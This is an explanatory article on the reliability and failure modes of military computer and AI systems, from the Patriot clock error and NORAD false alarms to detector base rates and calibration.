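# Reliability, failure modes and verification limits of AI and computer systems in military use

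## What reliability means for a computer system in war

Armed forces use computer systems to warn of attacks, find targets, plan operations and guide weapons. The reliability of such a system is the probability that it does what its users require, for a stated time and under stated conditions. The study of how these systems fail dates from the 1950s, when aerospace engineers created the discipline of system safety for the intercontinental missiles the United States was building, as Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recounts in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. For decades military computers ran only programs that people had written rule by rule. Armed forces have since added models whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Some recognise objects in images, and others, in use since the mid-2020s, are language models, which process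 and produce text.

### Fault, error and failure

Most of the vocabulary developed around the older software, and one case from Afghanistan illustrates nearly all of it. On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a command post north of Kandahar that US soldiers shared with Afghan allies. The bomb killed three Americans and five Afghans. It also injured 19 Americans, according to the Pentagon's count that day, reported in *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds* (Rhem, 2001).

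*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002) attributes its account of the cause to one unnamed senior defence official. An air controller on the ground was using a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban outpost. He had already calculated it once for a Navy fighter, in minutes and seconds. The B-52 crew needed decimal degrees, so he calculated it again, and he had just recorded the result when the battery died. He did not know that the receiver was programmed to show its own location when it started up, and after changing the battery he passed that location to the bomber.

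Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. At Kandahar the fault was the lack of any warning about the start-up rule. It had presumably lain dormant through many battery changes made at harmless moments. The error was the wrong pair of coordinates in the strike request, and the failure was the bombing of the command post. The controller could have caught the error before the strike by comparing the new reading with the one he had given the fighter, though the change of format made the two hard to compare at a glance.

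Suppose the receiver's written specification read "on starting up, show the present position". A program is correct if it does what its written specification says, so the receiver would have been correct. But the specification would not have covered a battery that dies after the user has measured a target and before he has reported it. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a National Research Council committee of experts, separates a system's requirements, which concern the physical world (the aircraft gets the enemy's position), from its specification, which covers only what the software does at its interface with that world (the screen shows these digits). A program can therefore satisfy its whole specification while the requirement goes unmet.

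Avižienis and colleagues still count that as a failure, because they judge a service by what the system is for rather than by its specification. They add that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may then dispute it. Loeb's official spoke of a serious training problem in the Air Force and the Army, and did not blame the design. An engineer could as easily blame the start-up rule, and the facts of the case don't settle which explanation is right.

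The case is probably typical of software failures in its cause. The National Research Council committee held that coding mistakes cause only a tiny proportion of software failures, and that most come from errors in working out the requirements, followed by poor design for human users. It made an exception for security weaknesses, most of which are in the code. The ranking deserves some caution, because the committee presented it as well known to software engineers while also complaining of a pervasive lack of evidence about how often software fails.

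### Reliability, safety and trustworthiness

A reliability figure means little unless it states the conditions it applies to. The receiver may have shown the right position nearly every time with a fresh battery, but it would have shown the wrong one every time to a controller who changed the battery mid-task and expected the target's coordinates to reappear.

Safety is separate from reliability. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Mostia, in *Process Automation Reliability vs. Safety*, credits Leveson with the point that reliability does not equal safety, because many accidents happen without any component failing. The Kandahar bomb flew accurately to the coordinates it had, so a more reliable bomb would have hit the same place. The two properties can also conflict, since a weapon that never fires endangers nobody but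 is useless.

A system is trustworthy when people have enough evidence to justify depending on it, whether or not it has ever failed. Trust requires less evidence. Avižienis and colleagues define it as accepted dependence, which can be unthinking, or even unwilling where no alternative exists. A soldier with only one receiver trusts it in that sense. The National Research Council committee wanted software treated as "guilty until proven innocent", with the developer required to state which properties the system has, in what surroundings and to what level, and then to support the claim. By this standard, a warning system with no recorded failures may still be untrustworthy if nobody has examined why it has none. If users know that a sensor fails once in fifty uses and plan around it, the sensor may be trustworthy.

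The evidence comes from verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it meets the real need in its real setting. (Between states, "verification" also means checking that the parties keep a treaty.) The receiver would have passed verification against the imagined specification. To validate it, testers would have had to give it to a controller while its battery was dying and an aircraft was on the way. Military test and evaluation, in which testers try out a system and judge the results before and after it enters service, should include both.

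How a system fails also matters. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system stops doing what its users require. Avižienis and colleagues sort failure modes by whether the output is wrong, early, late or missing, and by whether the system signals the failure. The receiver produced a wrong output and gave no signal. A blank screen would also have been a failure, but the controller would have noticed it.

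### Three kinds of system between detection and strike

After a sensor detects an object and before a weapon hits it, a person or machine must identify the object, decide whether to attack it, assign a weapon and guide that weapon to it. Conventional software helps at every step by processing radar returns, converting coordinates, tracking aircraft and steering missiles. Programmers write its rules, so engineers can at least compare its behaviour with a specification. Its distinctive weakness is that every copy contains the same design faults. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables many components or copies at once. Avižienis and colleagues point out that identical backups protect against hardware wear if parts fail independently, but not against a repeatable design fault.

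Trained recognition models work mainly at the identification step, where they turn images or other sensor data into labels such as "military vehicle". They can also run inside the weapon itself. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so if it relies on such a model, a wrong label can lead to a strike without anyone checking it. Developers train these models by supplying labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels mostly match. Because developers do not write down what a tank looks like, there is little specification against which to judge correctness in the strict sense. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, singles out deciding which requirements to test such a system against as a persistent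 difficulty.

Reliability then depends heavily on how closely the training and test examples resemble the battlefield. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained or tested a model on and the data it receives in use. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of an army deploying a vision model in jungle after developers trained it mostly on desert terrain. The National Academies committee drew a similar lesson from Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI programme whose developers had to retrain the models as operating conditions changed.

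Language models are used between identification and the order to attack. They can summarise intelligence reports, draft plans and propose targets, usually as part of a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets, plans or assessments to a person who decides. Such systems may also contain conventional software and recognition models. Browne and Bailey describe the characteristic fault of language models, hallucination, in which the model produces a plausible but false statement. In the terms used above, this is a wrong output without a signal, because the false statement is as fluent as a true one. Testers also face the oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding whether an output is right. They can redo a coordinate conversion, and they can often send someone to check what a photograph shows, but a plan of attack has no known correct answer to compare it with. Much therefore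 depends on the person who decides, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

### Why war makes reliability hard to know

Banks, hospitals and airlines have learned a fair amount about how their computers fail. Four features of war make it harder to learn how military computers fail.

In war, an enemy chooses some of a computer system's inputs and looks for ones that make it fail, whereas in most engineering such inputs arise by chance. *DEVCOM Analysis Center* (Bond, 2025), an article on the US Army office that assesses equipment reliability, lists camouflage that tricks detection algorithms, false road markings that misdirect vehicles, and the poisoning of models. A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs holds only until the enemy finds inputs that cause more failures, which limits how well any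 test statistics can predict reliability in war.

Some military systems are also rarely used for their real purpose, which makes their reliability hard to judge. Airliners add to their record with every day's flights, but a missile-warning system may wait decades for the event it was built to report, and exercises have to substitute until then. This matters because most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive, as Avižienis and colleagues observe, and become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside demand. The Kandahar fault was somewhat similar, since it did harm only because a battery died in the short gap between measuring a target and reporting it.

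Secrecy also makes military failures hard to study. When Loeb wrote, more than three months after the bombing, US Central Command had not released its investigation and declined to comment. Published accounts differ on how the wrong position reached the bomber. In Loeb's account the controller passed it on himself, while in Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire*, from 2014, the restarted receiver transmitted it. The difference matters to an engineer because a person who reads out a number has a chance to question it. Civilian failures often go unreported too, and military classification adds to whatever reluctance causes this. The National Research Council committee cites a 1986 government study that surveyed over 1,000 medical device failures and found that only 1% had been reported to the regulator.

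The last feature is that there is little time to correct errors. Even in peacetime, a system can stay in service with a known fault. The National Research Council committee describes a failure in September 2004, when software at an air-traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, shut down and cut off voice contact with aircraft. The aviation authority knew of the bug, was already distributing a patch and had ordered a restart every 30 days until it was installed. Staff had not followed the order, and the backup failed within a minute of starting. Aircraft came too close to one another at least five times, and only separate warning equipment on board prevented collisions. The Kandahar controller had a bomber approaching and no such second safeguard, and the damage from a bomb cannot be reversed as an outage can.

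### What "90% accurate" leaves out

A detector can mislead its users even when they know its error rates, because false alarms can outnumber correct detections when targets are rare. Suppose a recognition model examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. If it finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it flags 90 military vehicles and 495 non-military ones. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

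| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as military | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The model flags 585 vehicles and is right about 90 of them. Its precision, the share of its target labels that are right, is 90 divided by 585, or about 15%. Roughly eleven civilian vehicles carry the label for every two military ones. The cause is the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines, which here is 1%. Five per cent of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a very small one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real targets that the system detects and *f* the share of everything else that it wrongly flags, then

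precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If half of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the same model would flag 4,500 correctly and 250 wrongly, for a precision of about 95%. A test range with as many tanks as lorries will therefore overstate the precision of a detector that an army means to use over a city, where a much smaller share of vehicles is military.

A claim that a system is "90% accurate" is hard to interpret without knowing what the 90% is a share of. In the example, the model finds 90% of the military vehicles and labels 95% of all vehicles correctly, but only 15% of the vehicles it flags as military are actually military. The 95% figure is the least useful, because a program that labelled every vehicle civilian would score 99% without finding any targets. The 15% figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to fire at a flagged vehicle. Raising it to 90% without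 losing any correct detections would mean cutting the wrong flags from 495 to 10, or from one civilian vehicle in 20 to about one in a thousand.

Nuclear attack warning is the extreme case because the base rate of real attacks has so far been zero. Every alarm has therefore been false, including the one the rising moon set off in 1960, and better sensors could not have made any of them true.

A second check helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In that case, a second detector with the same error rates that examines the 585 flagged vehicles will confirm 81 of the military vehicles and about 25 of the civilian ones, which raises precision to roughly 77% but misses nine more targets. If both models were trained on the same images and mistake the same farm lorries for rocket launchers, the second will confirm nearly all of the first one's errors and precision will stay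 close to 15%. Precision will also stay close to 15% if the second check is a human reviewer who approves whatever the screen shows.

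## How conventional software fails in weapons and warning systems

Programmers write the rules of conventional software explicitly, so investigators can usually trace a failure to a particular calculation, component or decision. In 1991, a rounding error left an American missile battery unable to track its target, and 28 people died. False alarms of nuclear attack in American warning systems came from a gap in a specification in 1960, test data on a live system in 1979 and a broken chip in 1980.

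### Numerical error: Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence missile battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. GAO staff interviewed the officials who maintained the software and checked the Army's explanation against the program.

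A Patriot radar first searches a wide area of sky. When it detects an object that resembles a Scud missile, the computer predicts where the object will be next, and the radar then processes only the echoes from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If an object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a confirmed Scud. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in that time puts the gate in the wrong place.

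The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program had to convert that count into seconds. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a computer scientist's article from July 1992, reconstructs the arithmetic. Converting the count means multiplying it by 0.1, which in binary is 0.000110011001100…, a pattern that never ends. The computer's registers held only 24 bits. Cutting the number off after 23 binary places leaves 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or about 0.0999999046, so each tick of the clock came out roughly 0.0000000954 seconds short. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

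100 hours = 360,000 seconds = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far the gate would move as the error grew.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift was five times as large. GAO's distances for the shift imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour GAO gives elsewhere, the shift at 100 hours would be about 575 metres, but the missile would still be well outside the gate.

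Skeel noticed that a slow clock does not fully explain the failure. The computer needed only the interval between two radar pulses to predict a position, and if both readings were 0.34 seconds slow, subtracting one from the other would remove nearly all the error. He later learned that programmers had modified the software to handle fast ballistic missiles and had added a more accurate routine for converting the time. About half a dozen places in the program needed the routine, but the programmers had not inserted it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. If the second pulse came one second after the first, the computer would have used an interval of 1.34 seconds and put the gate more than half a kilometre too far along the missile's path. Skeel does not name his informants, and GAO does not mention the partial repair. His account is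 still more convincing, because the errors would have cancelled without an inconsistency like this.

Software repairs often introduce new errors. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) cites an estimate that 20% to 50% of fixes do so. One of its examples is the first space shuttle launch, which a software problem delayed at the last minute. A patch for an earlier timing bug had created a 1-in-67 chance that the onboard computers would start up out of step with one another.

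The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place. It would never have run long enough that way for the drift to matter. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in one place and ran for days. Israeli crews attached data recorders to theirs and reported on 11 February that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had decided not to use recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

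The Army had two weeks between the Israeli report and the attack. Its engineers finished a correction by 16 February, but nobody used the Israeli data to calculate how long a battery could safely run, which simple proportion puts at 20 hours. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" without giving a figure, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

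Skeel also reports serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the barracks. In 2003, Patriots failed in the opposite way by shooting down friendly aircraft.

### A missing case in the specification: the moon, 1960

On 5 October 1960 the warning system at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. A radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon. According to Borning, the people who wrote the specification had never considered the moon. The radar was working, and the software was presumably following its specification. The 99.9% could only reflect how well the echoes matched the designers' description of an attack, and did not account for the chance that the description was incomplete.

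As Borning observes, routine operation quickly exposes a gap like this one, because the moon rises every day. But a gap that matters only during a crisis or a war can stay hidden throughout peacetime. Some gaps that matter in peacetime also take years to appear. In October 1979, a radar built to detect submarine-launched missiles picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and reported a launch and a point of impact. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) accepted that similar errors could happen again "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

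Software can fire the wrong weapon even when it works as designed. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a planned test in which a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front of him and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Its designers had programmed it to substitute another missile when the chosen one was badly placed, which apparently nobody involved in the test knew. The pilot had followed his instructions and no part of the aircraft had broken, so a search for failed components would have found nothing.

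In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used one of Leveson's methods to look for such gaps before its new missile defence system entered service. Analysts start from an outcome they want to prevent, here the accidental launch of an interceptor. They list the commands that could contribute to it and ask in what circumstances the system might issue each one wrongly. The published examples describe a similar, fictional system because the real design is secret.

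In one example, the fire-control computer enables the launchers when an operator gives permission to fire and the system has at least one "active" track of a threat. Operators choose the rules that make old tracks inactive. If an operator switches off all of these rules, every track stays active indefinitely, and a permission entered by accident would enable the launchers even when no threat is present. In another example, the enable and disable commands travel by separate channels, so a delayed "enable" could arrive after the "disable" meant to cancel it. Neither mistake would launch an interceptor by itself, but either could in combination with other mistimed commands.

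### Hardware fault and poor message design: June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, the screens at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) to the Armed Services Committee, SAC staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launches. SAC's duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to start their engines so they could escape if the attack was real. The screens cleared and then showed intercontinental missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's command centre received indications of submarine-launched missiles. Borning writes that the alert was cancelled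 after three minutes and 12 seconds.

The fault was in a chip in a communications computer, which took the results of NORAD's analysis and turned them into messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, this computer sent filler messages continuously. The filler had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and both the spaces and the command posts affected varied at random. (Borning writes of random digits, but Hart and Goldwater, his main source, specify the 2s.)

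One wrong character was enough to turn a line check into an attack report. Borning calls it a grave oversight that such critical messages carried no parity digit or similar check to reveal when part of a message had changed. On that view, the case was as much a design error as a chip failure. NORAD's staff could tell SAC that the sensors showed nothing, but they could not see the false numbers on SAC's screens because they had no display of what their own computer was sending.

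On 6 June 1980, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration as during the false warning of 3 June, hoping to reproduce and locate the error. The error recurred, false reports again reached SAC and the Pentagon, and bomber crews again started their engines. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that the information was almost identical to that of 3 June.

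NORAD then removed the fields for missile counts from the filler, added checks on outgoing messages and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC's duty officers had previously been ordered to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, they had to compare NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors. GAO testified in 1985 that the chip cost 46 cents and that correcting the chip problem, the test procedures and the test facilities cost over $16 million.

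### Operator and configuration error: November 1979

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing. In Borning's account, someone fed a test tape of a simulated attack into a NORAD computer that was connected to the live warning system through human error. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the display matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The display appeared at all four command posts. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their aircraft and at least ten fighters took off.

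To fix this, NORAD built a separate facility in Colorado Springs where programmers could develop and test software away from the operational computers in Cheyenne Mountain. GAO's account implies that, until then, keeping an exercise from being mistaken for a warning of war had depended on staff setting up the equipment correctly every time.

It is less certain how seriously officials took the alarm. Defence officials said at the time that staff were sceptical of it and had not thought it urgent enough to notify top leaders, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). That account is hard to reconcile with the record of a threat assessment conference, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

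Sources also disagree about when a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report an attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, dates the episode to November 1979 and says Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when the alarm proved false. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980 and gives the number of missiles as 2,200. A number made up of 2s and 0s would fit the June date, when the faulty chip was replacing zeros with 2s, but this is only suggestive.

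### What stopped the alarms

NORAD's officers had a lot of practice with false indications. They held 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. They held thousands more for routine events. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment produced a false message perhaps two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June 1980.

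Air Force staff gave three reasons for rejecting the warnings of 3 June: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and the command posts were seeing different things when they should all have had the same data. The random fault made the warnings easier to reject. If the chip had added the same believable number to every message, staff would have had only the first reason.

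In November 1979, a single source sent realistic test data simulating an attack to every command post, so agreement between the screens was not evidence that the attack was real. Staff had to rely on separate sensors. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. The warning system's designers had deliberately used two physical effects, the heat of a rocket motor as seen by satellite and the radar echo of the missile in flight, because a mistake about one is unlikely to coincide with a mistake about the other.

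The Soviet Union also had a false alarm in September 1983, when its warning system malfunctioned and indicated approaching American missiles. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits a sceptical duty officer alone with preventing a retaliatory launch. That claim may be too strong, since it assumes that none of his superiors would have questioned the warning. The account still suggests that one person's scepticism mattered more there than in the American cases, where several command posts compared their data. Writing less than four years after the incident, Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed in this way.

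These checks took time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and American early-warning radars could detect one about halfway through its flight. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast leave less time.

People who studied the American alarms disagree about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Borning agreed, and concluded the same about November 1979. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are partly about different things, because starting the engines of a hundred bombers is a significant reaction even when nobody is close to launching a missile.

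### Borning on launch-on-warning and interacting alerts

Borning worried most that military policy would remove the time in which people had caught these errors. Launch-on-warning is a policy of firing missiles in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. It became more appealing as missiles became accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos, because a country that waited might lose its land-based force. The Soviet Union had less time to decide, because American Pershing II missiles in Europe would have reached their targets in 12 minutes or less. The six minutes that American officers needed to catch the error in November 1979 would have taken up at least half of that time.

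The physicist Richard Garwin argued that a launch-on-warning system could be safe enough to keep in reserve, in case American submarines became vulnerable. Redundant satellite sensors would detect the attack, and about 50 missiles would launch unarmed and be armed in flight only if they received a coded command. Garwin calculated that random signals had almost no chance of matching the code.

Borning accepted the calculation but thought it misleading because it left out everything else that could go wrong. The plan relied on one type of sensor, so it gave up confirmation by radar. It also did not account for how the launch would look to officers in Moscow, who would see 50 missiles approaching and could not know they were unarmed. The second objection seems harder to answer, since better American equipment would not change what the Soviets saw.

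In the 1980s it was unclear whether the United States or the Soviet Union had a policy of launch-on-warning. The Soviet defence minister denied in 1983 that his country was adopting one. An American general testified that launch-on-warning was an option the United States had to keep, and Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that the country relied heavily on it in practice. Borning thought that any government adopting the policy would almost certainly activate it only in a crisis. That restriction would amount to admitting that the warning system was not fully reliable, and the policy would be active when mistakes were most dangerous.

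Borning also argues that American and Soviet alerts could reinforce each other. A chip failure in June 1980 led about 100 bomber crews to start their engines, put missile crews on higher alert and sent a command aircraft into the air over the Pacific. Soviet observers could have seen some of these preparations and responded with their own, which American sensors would then have detected as further signs of war. Borning therefore treats the two countries' warning systems and forces as one interacting system. He thought human checks could contain a mistake or two in calm periods, but that in a crisis officers would be slower to blame a computer and each side would react faster to the other.

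The evidence for this feedback is weaker than that for the false alarms. Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness in June 1980, though they would not promise the same for another false alarm. Borning relied instead on precedents such as the mobilisations of 1914 and the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. That night American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. One general reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which then meant a single massive nuclear attack.

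The Soviet war scare of 1983 began two months after that September's false alarm, and Soviet nuclear forces went on alert. A declassified American report concluded that Soviet leaders had believed the United States was seeking superiority for a possible first strike. The World's account does not connect the malfunction to the scare, but a similar malfunction during the scare would have reached officers who already expected an attack.

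Peacetime records could not establish how the combined system would behave on high alert. Borning pointed out that, as far as the public knew, the two countries' systems had never operated on high alert at the same time, and that the highest level of American warning conference had never met. He and the software engineer David Parnas made the same point about the proposed American shield against ballistic missiles. Borning thought a combination of a crisis, interacting alerts and a fault was a greater danger than an isolated computer error. One long-term remedy he discussed was Blair's proposal to withhold authority for any nuclear response for 24 hours after an attack, provided that the command system could survive that long.

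### Leveson on conservative design

Leveson attributes the absence of a catastrophe mainly to very conservative engineering and to keeping software out of critical functions. Her clearest evidence is that bomb designers relied on simple mechanical devices, rather than software, to prevent accidental nuclear detonation. No such detonation occurred in several accidents involving nuclear weapons, including those at Thule and at Palomares in Spain.

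Her explanation fits the warning system less well. Hart and Goldwater thought missile warning was impossible without computers, and parts of NORAD's system were far from conservative. GAO found that eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices had shared the development of NORAD's new computers, and that higher commands had imposed a standard model that did not meet NORAD's needs. The conservative part was the arrangement around the computers. Separate sensors fed separate command posts, and only people could order a response. Even this supports only a limited conclusion, because a moderately unsafe system that had been lucky would also be expected to produce a few alarms and no disaster.

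Leveson does not expect the old approach to last, since new command systems will contain much more software. She argues that engineers still treat accidents as the result of broken parts, and that their main methods of safety analysis, which are 50 to 75 years old, miss accidents like the Navy pilot's. She would remove unnecessary complexity, prefer hardware to software where engineers can give stronger assurance of the hardware, and keep AI out of nuclear command altogether because nobody can yet show that it is trustworthy enough. She thinks good software is possible and cites the space shuttle's flight software, which had very few errors in flight. NASA achieved this by specifying requirements in detail before anyone wrote code and by closely controlling its contractors for decades.

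### Security flaws

An intruder can deliberately cause the same kinds of failure that a chip and a tape caused by accident. In 2018, GAO reviewed the cybersecurity of new American weapon systems. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force* (Borja, 2020) quotes the review's main finding that testers using fairly simple tools took control of systems and went largely unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. GAO confirmed that the review covered nuclear weapon systems, but it did not name the weapons or describe the flaws in detail, so outsiders cannot judge how serious each flaw was.

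A capable intruder might try to recreate the November 1979 false alarm by inserting a realistic attack into the warning computers. The attack would appear at every command post, and operators would again have to check the separate sensors to find out that it was false. If the intruder could also alter the sensor data, that check would fail. Leveson therefore wants engineers to treat safety and security as one problem, and to design systems in which someone who breaks in still cannot do serious harm.

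For years, officials had incomplete knowledge of these weaknesses. President Obama ordered a study of the land-based missiles' cyber vulnerabilities in 2010, and its conclusions remain classified. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2013 that nobody had carried out a full cyber inspection of the rest of the nuclear arsenal. In 2017 the board called for an immediate programme to help certify nuclear forces against cyber attack.

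Late repairs are expensive and sometimes impossible. GAO's 2018 review warned that adding security after development is harder and costlier than designing it in. Borja cites Spectre, a class of design vulnerabilities in nearly all modern processors, which researchers identified in January 2018. Manufacturers issued many software patches, but none solved the problem completely. Customers could not fix it by replacing their chips, because every chip then on sale had the same flaw. Spectre was a common-cause fault on a far larger scale than NORAD's, and a military buyer of commercial processors would inherit it.

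Some purely physical protections conflict with the demand for speed. During maintenance, crews secure an American land-based missile with extra pins or manual switches that prevent a launch. Borja notes that using these devices every day would make the Air Force's 400 or so deployed missiles safer. But a maintenance team would then have to visit each missile and release it by hand before a launch, which no team could do within minutes of a warning.

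## How trained recognition systems fail

Investigators of the Patriot failure could identify the routine that mishandled the time. A trained recognition model has no comparable routine for "tank" to inspect, so people who want to explain one of its mistakes usually start by asking how its training examples differed from the scene in front of the sensor.

### From labelled images to a target label

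To train a detector, people first draw boxes around objects in images and label each box, for example as a lorry or a rocket launcher. For radar or sound, they mark stretches of signal instead. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven.

The model's first outputs are close to random. Training compares them with the annotators' labels, adjusts each of the model's internal numbers (often millions) slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over all the training images. Developers hold back some labelled images from training so that they can test the model on them.

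For each object, the finished model outputs a box and a score for every label on its list. In one common design it first calculates a raw number *z* for each label, then converts these into scores that add up to one:

score for label *i* = e^(*zᵢ*) / (e^(*z₁*) + e^(*z₂*) + … + e^(*zₙ*))

If the raw numbers are 4 for "launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "building", the launcher's score is about 0.94. The scores must add up to one even when the object is something else, such as a combine harvester, so one of the three labels may still score high. Developers can add a label for "none of these", but it works reliably only for objects similar to the examples they collected for it.

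A recognition system labels an object as a target when the object's score passes a threshold, which somebody has to choose. In an invented example, developers test a detector on 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers.

| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of launchers found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90 | 60 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 70 | 14 | 70% | 83% |
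| 0.95 | 40 | 2 | 40% | 95% |

Analysts who will recheck every flagged vehicle might prefer the lowest threshold, while a weapon that attacks whatever it flags needs a very high one. The precision figures hold only where a tenth of vehicles are launchers, because of the base-rate effect described earlier.

A hard threshold is also unstable. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives the example of a light that turns green above 50% and red below it, so that tiny fluctuations around 50% change the output completely. With a threshold of 0.80, a vehicle whose score moves between 0.79 and 0.81 from one video frame to the next would keep appearing and disappearing as a target. Engineers can sometimes fix this by using two thresholds, for instance applying the label at 0.80 and removing it only below 0.70.

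### Scores that overstate certainty

A model is calibrated if about 90% of the detections it scores at 0.9 are right, about 60% of those it scores at 0.6, and so on. People naturally read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right, but this is justified only if the model is calibrated. The next table, whose figures are also invented, shows a model that is calibrated on the test range and badly overconfident in the field.

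| Average score | Detections in each setting | Right on the test range | Right in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 50 (25%) |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 20 (20%) |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and success rate, weighted by the number of detections. It is zero on the range, but in the field it is (200 × 0.65 + 100 × 0.40) / 300, or about 0.57. An officer who set the threshold near 0.9 to accept one error in ten would get about three errors in every four labels in the field.

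The field result in the top row is copied from a real 2021 case, and the technology involved is now dated. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described the test of an experimental target-recognition program in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the program then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90% was the program's own estimate of its success rate, which nobody had measured.

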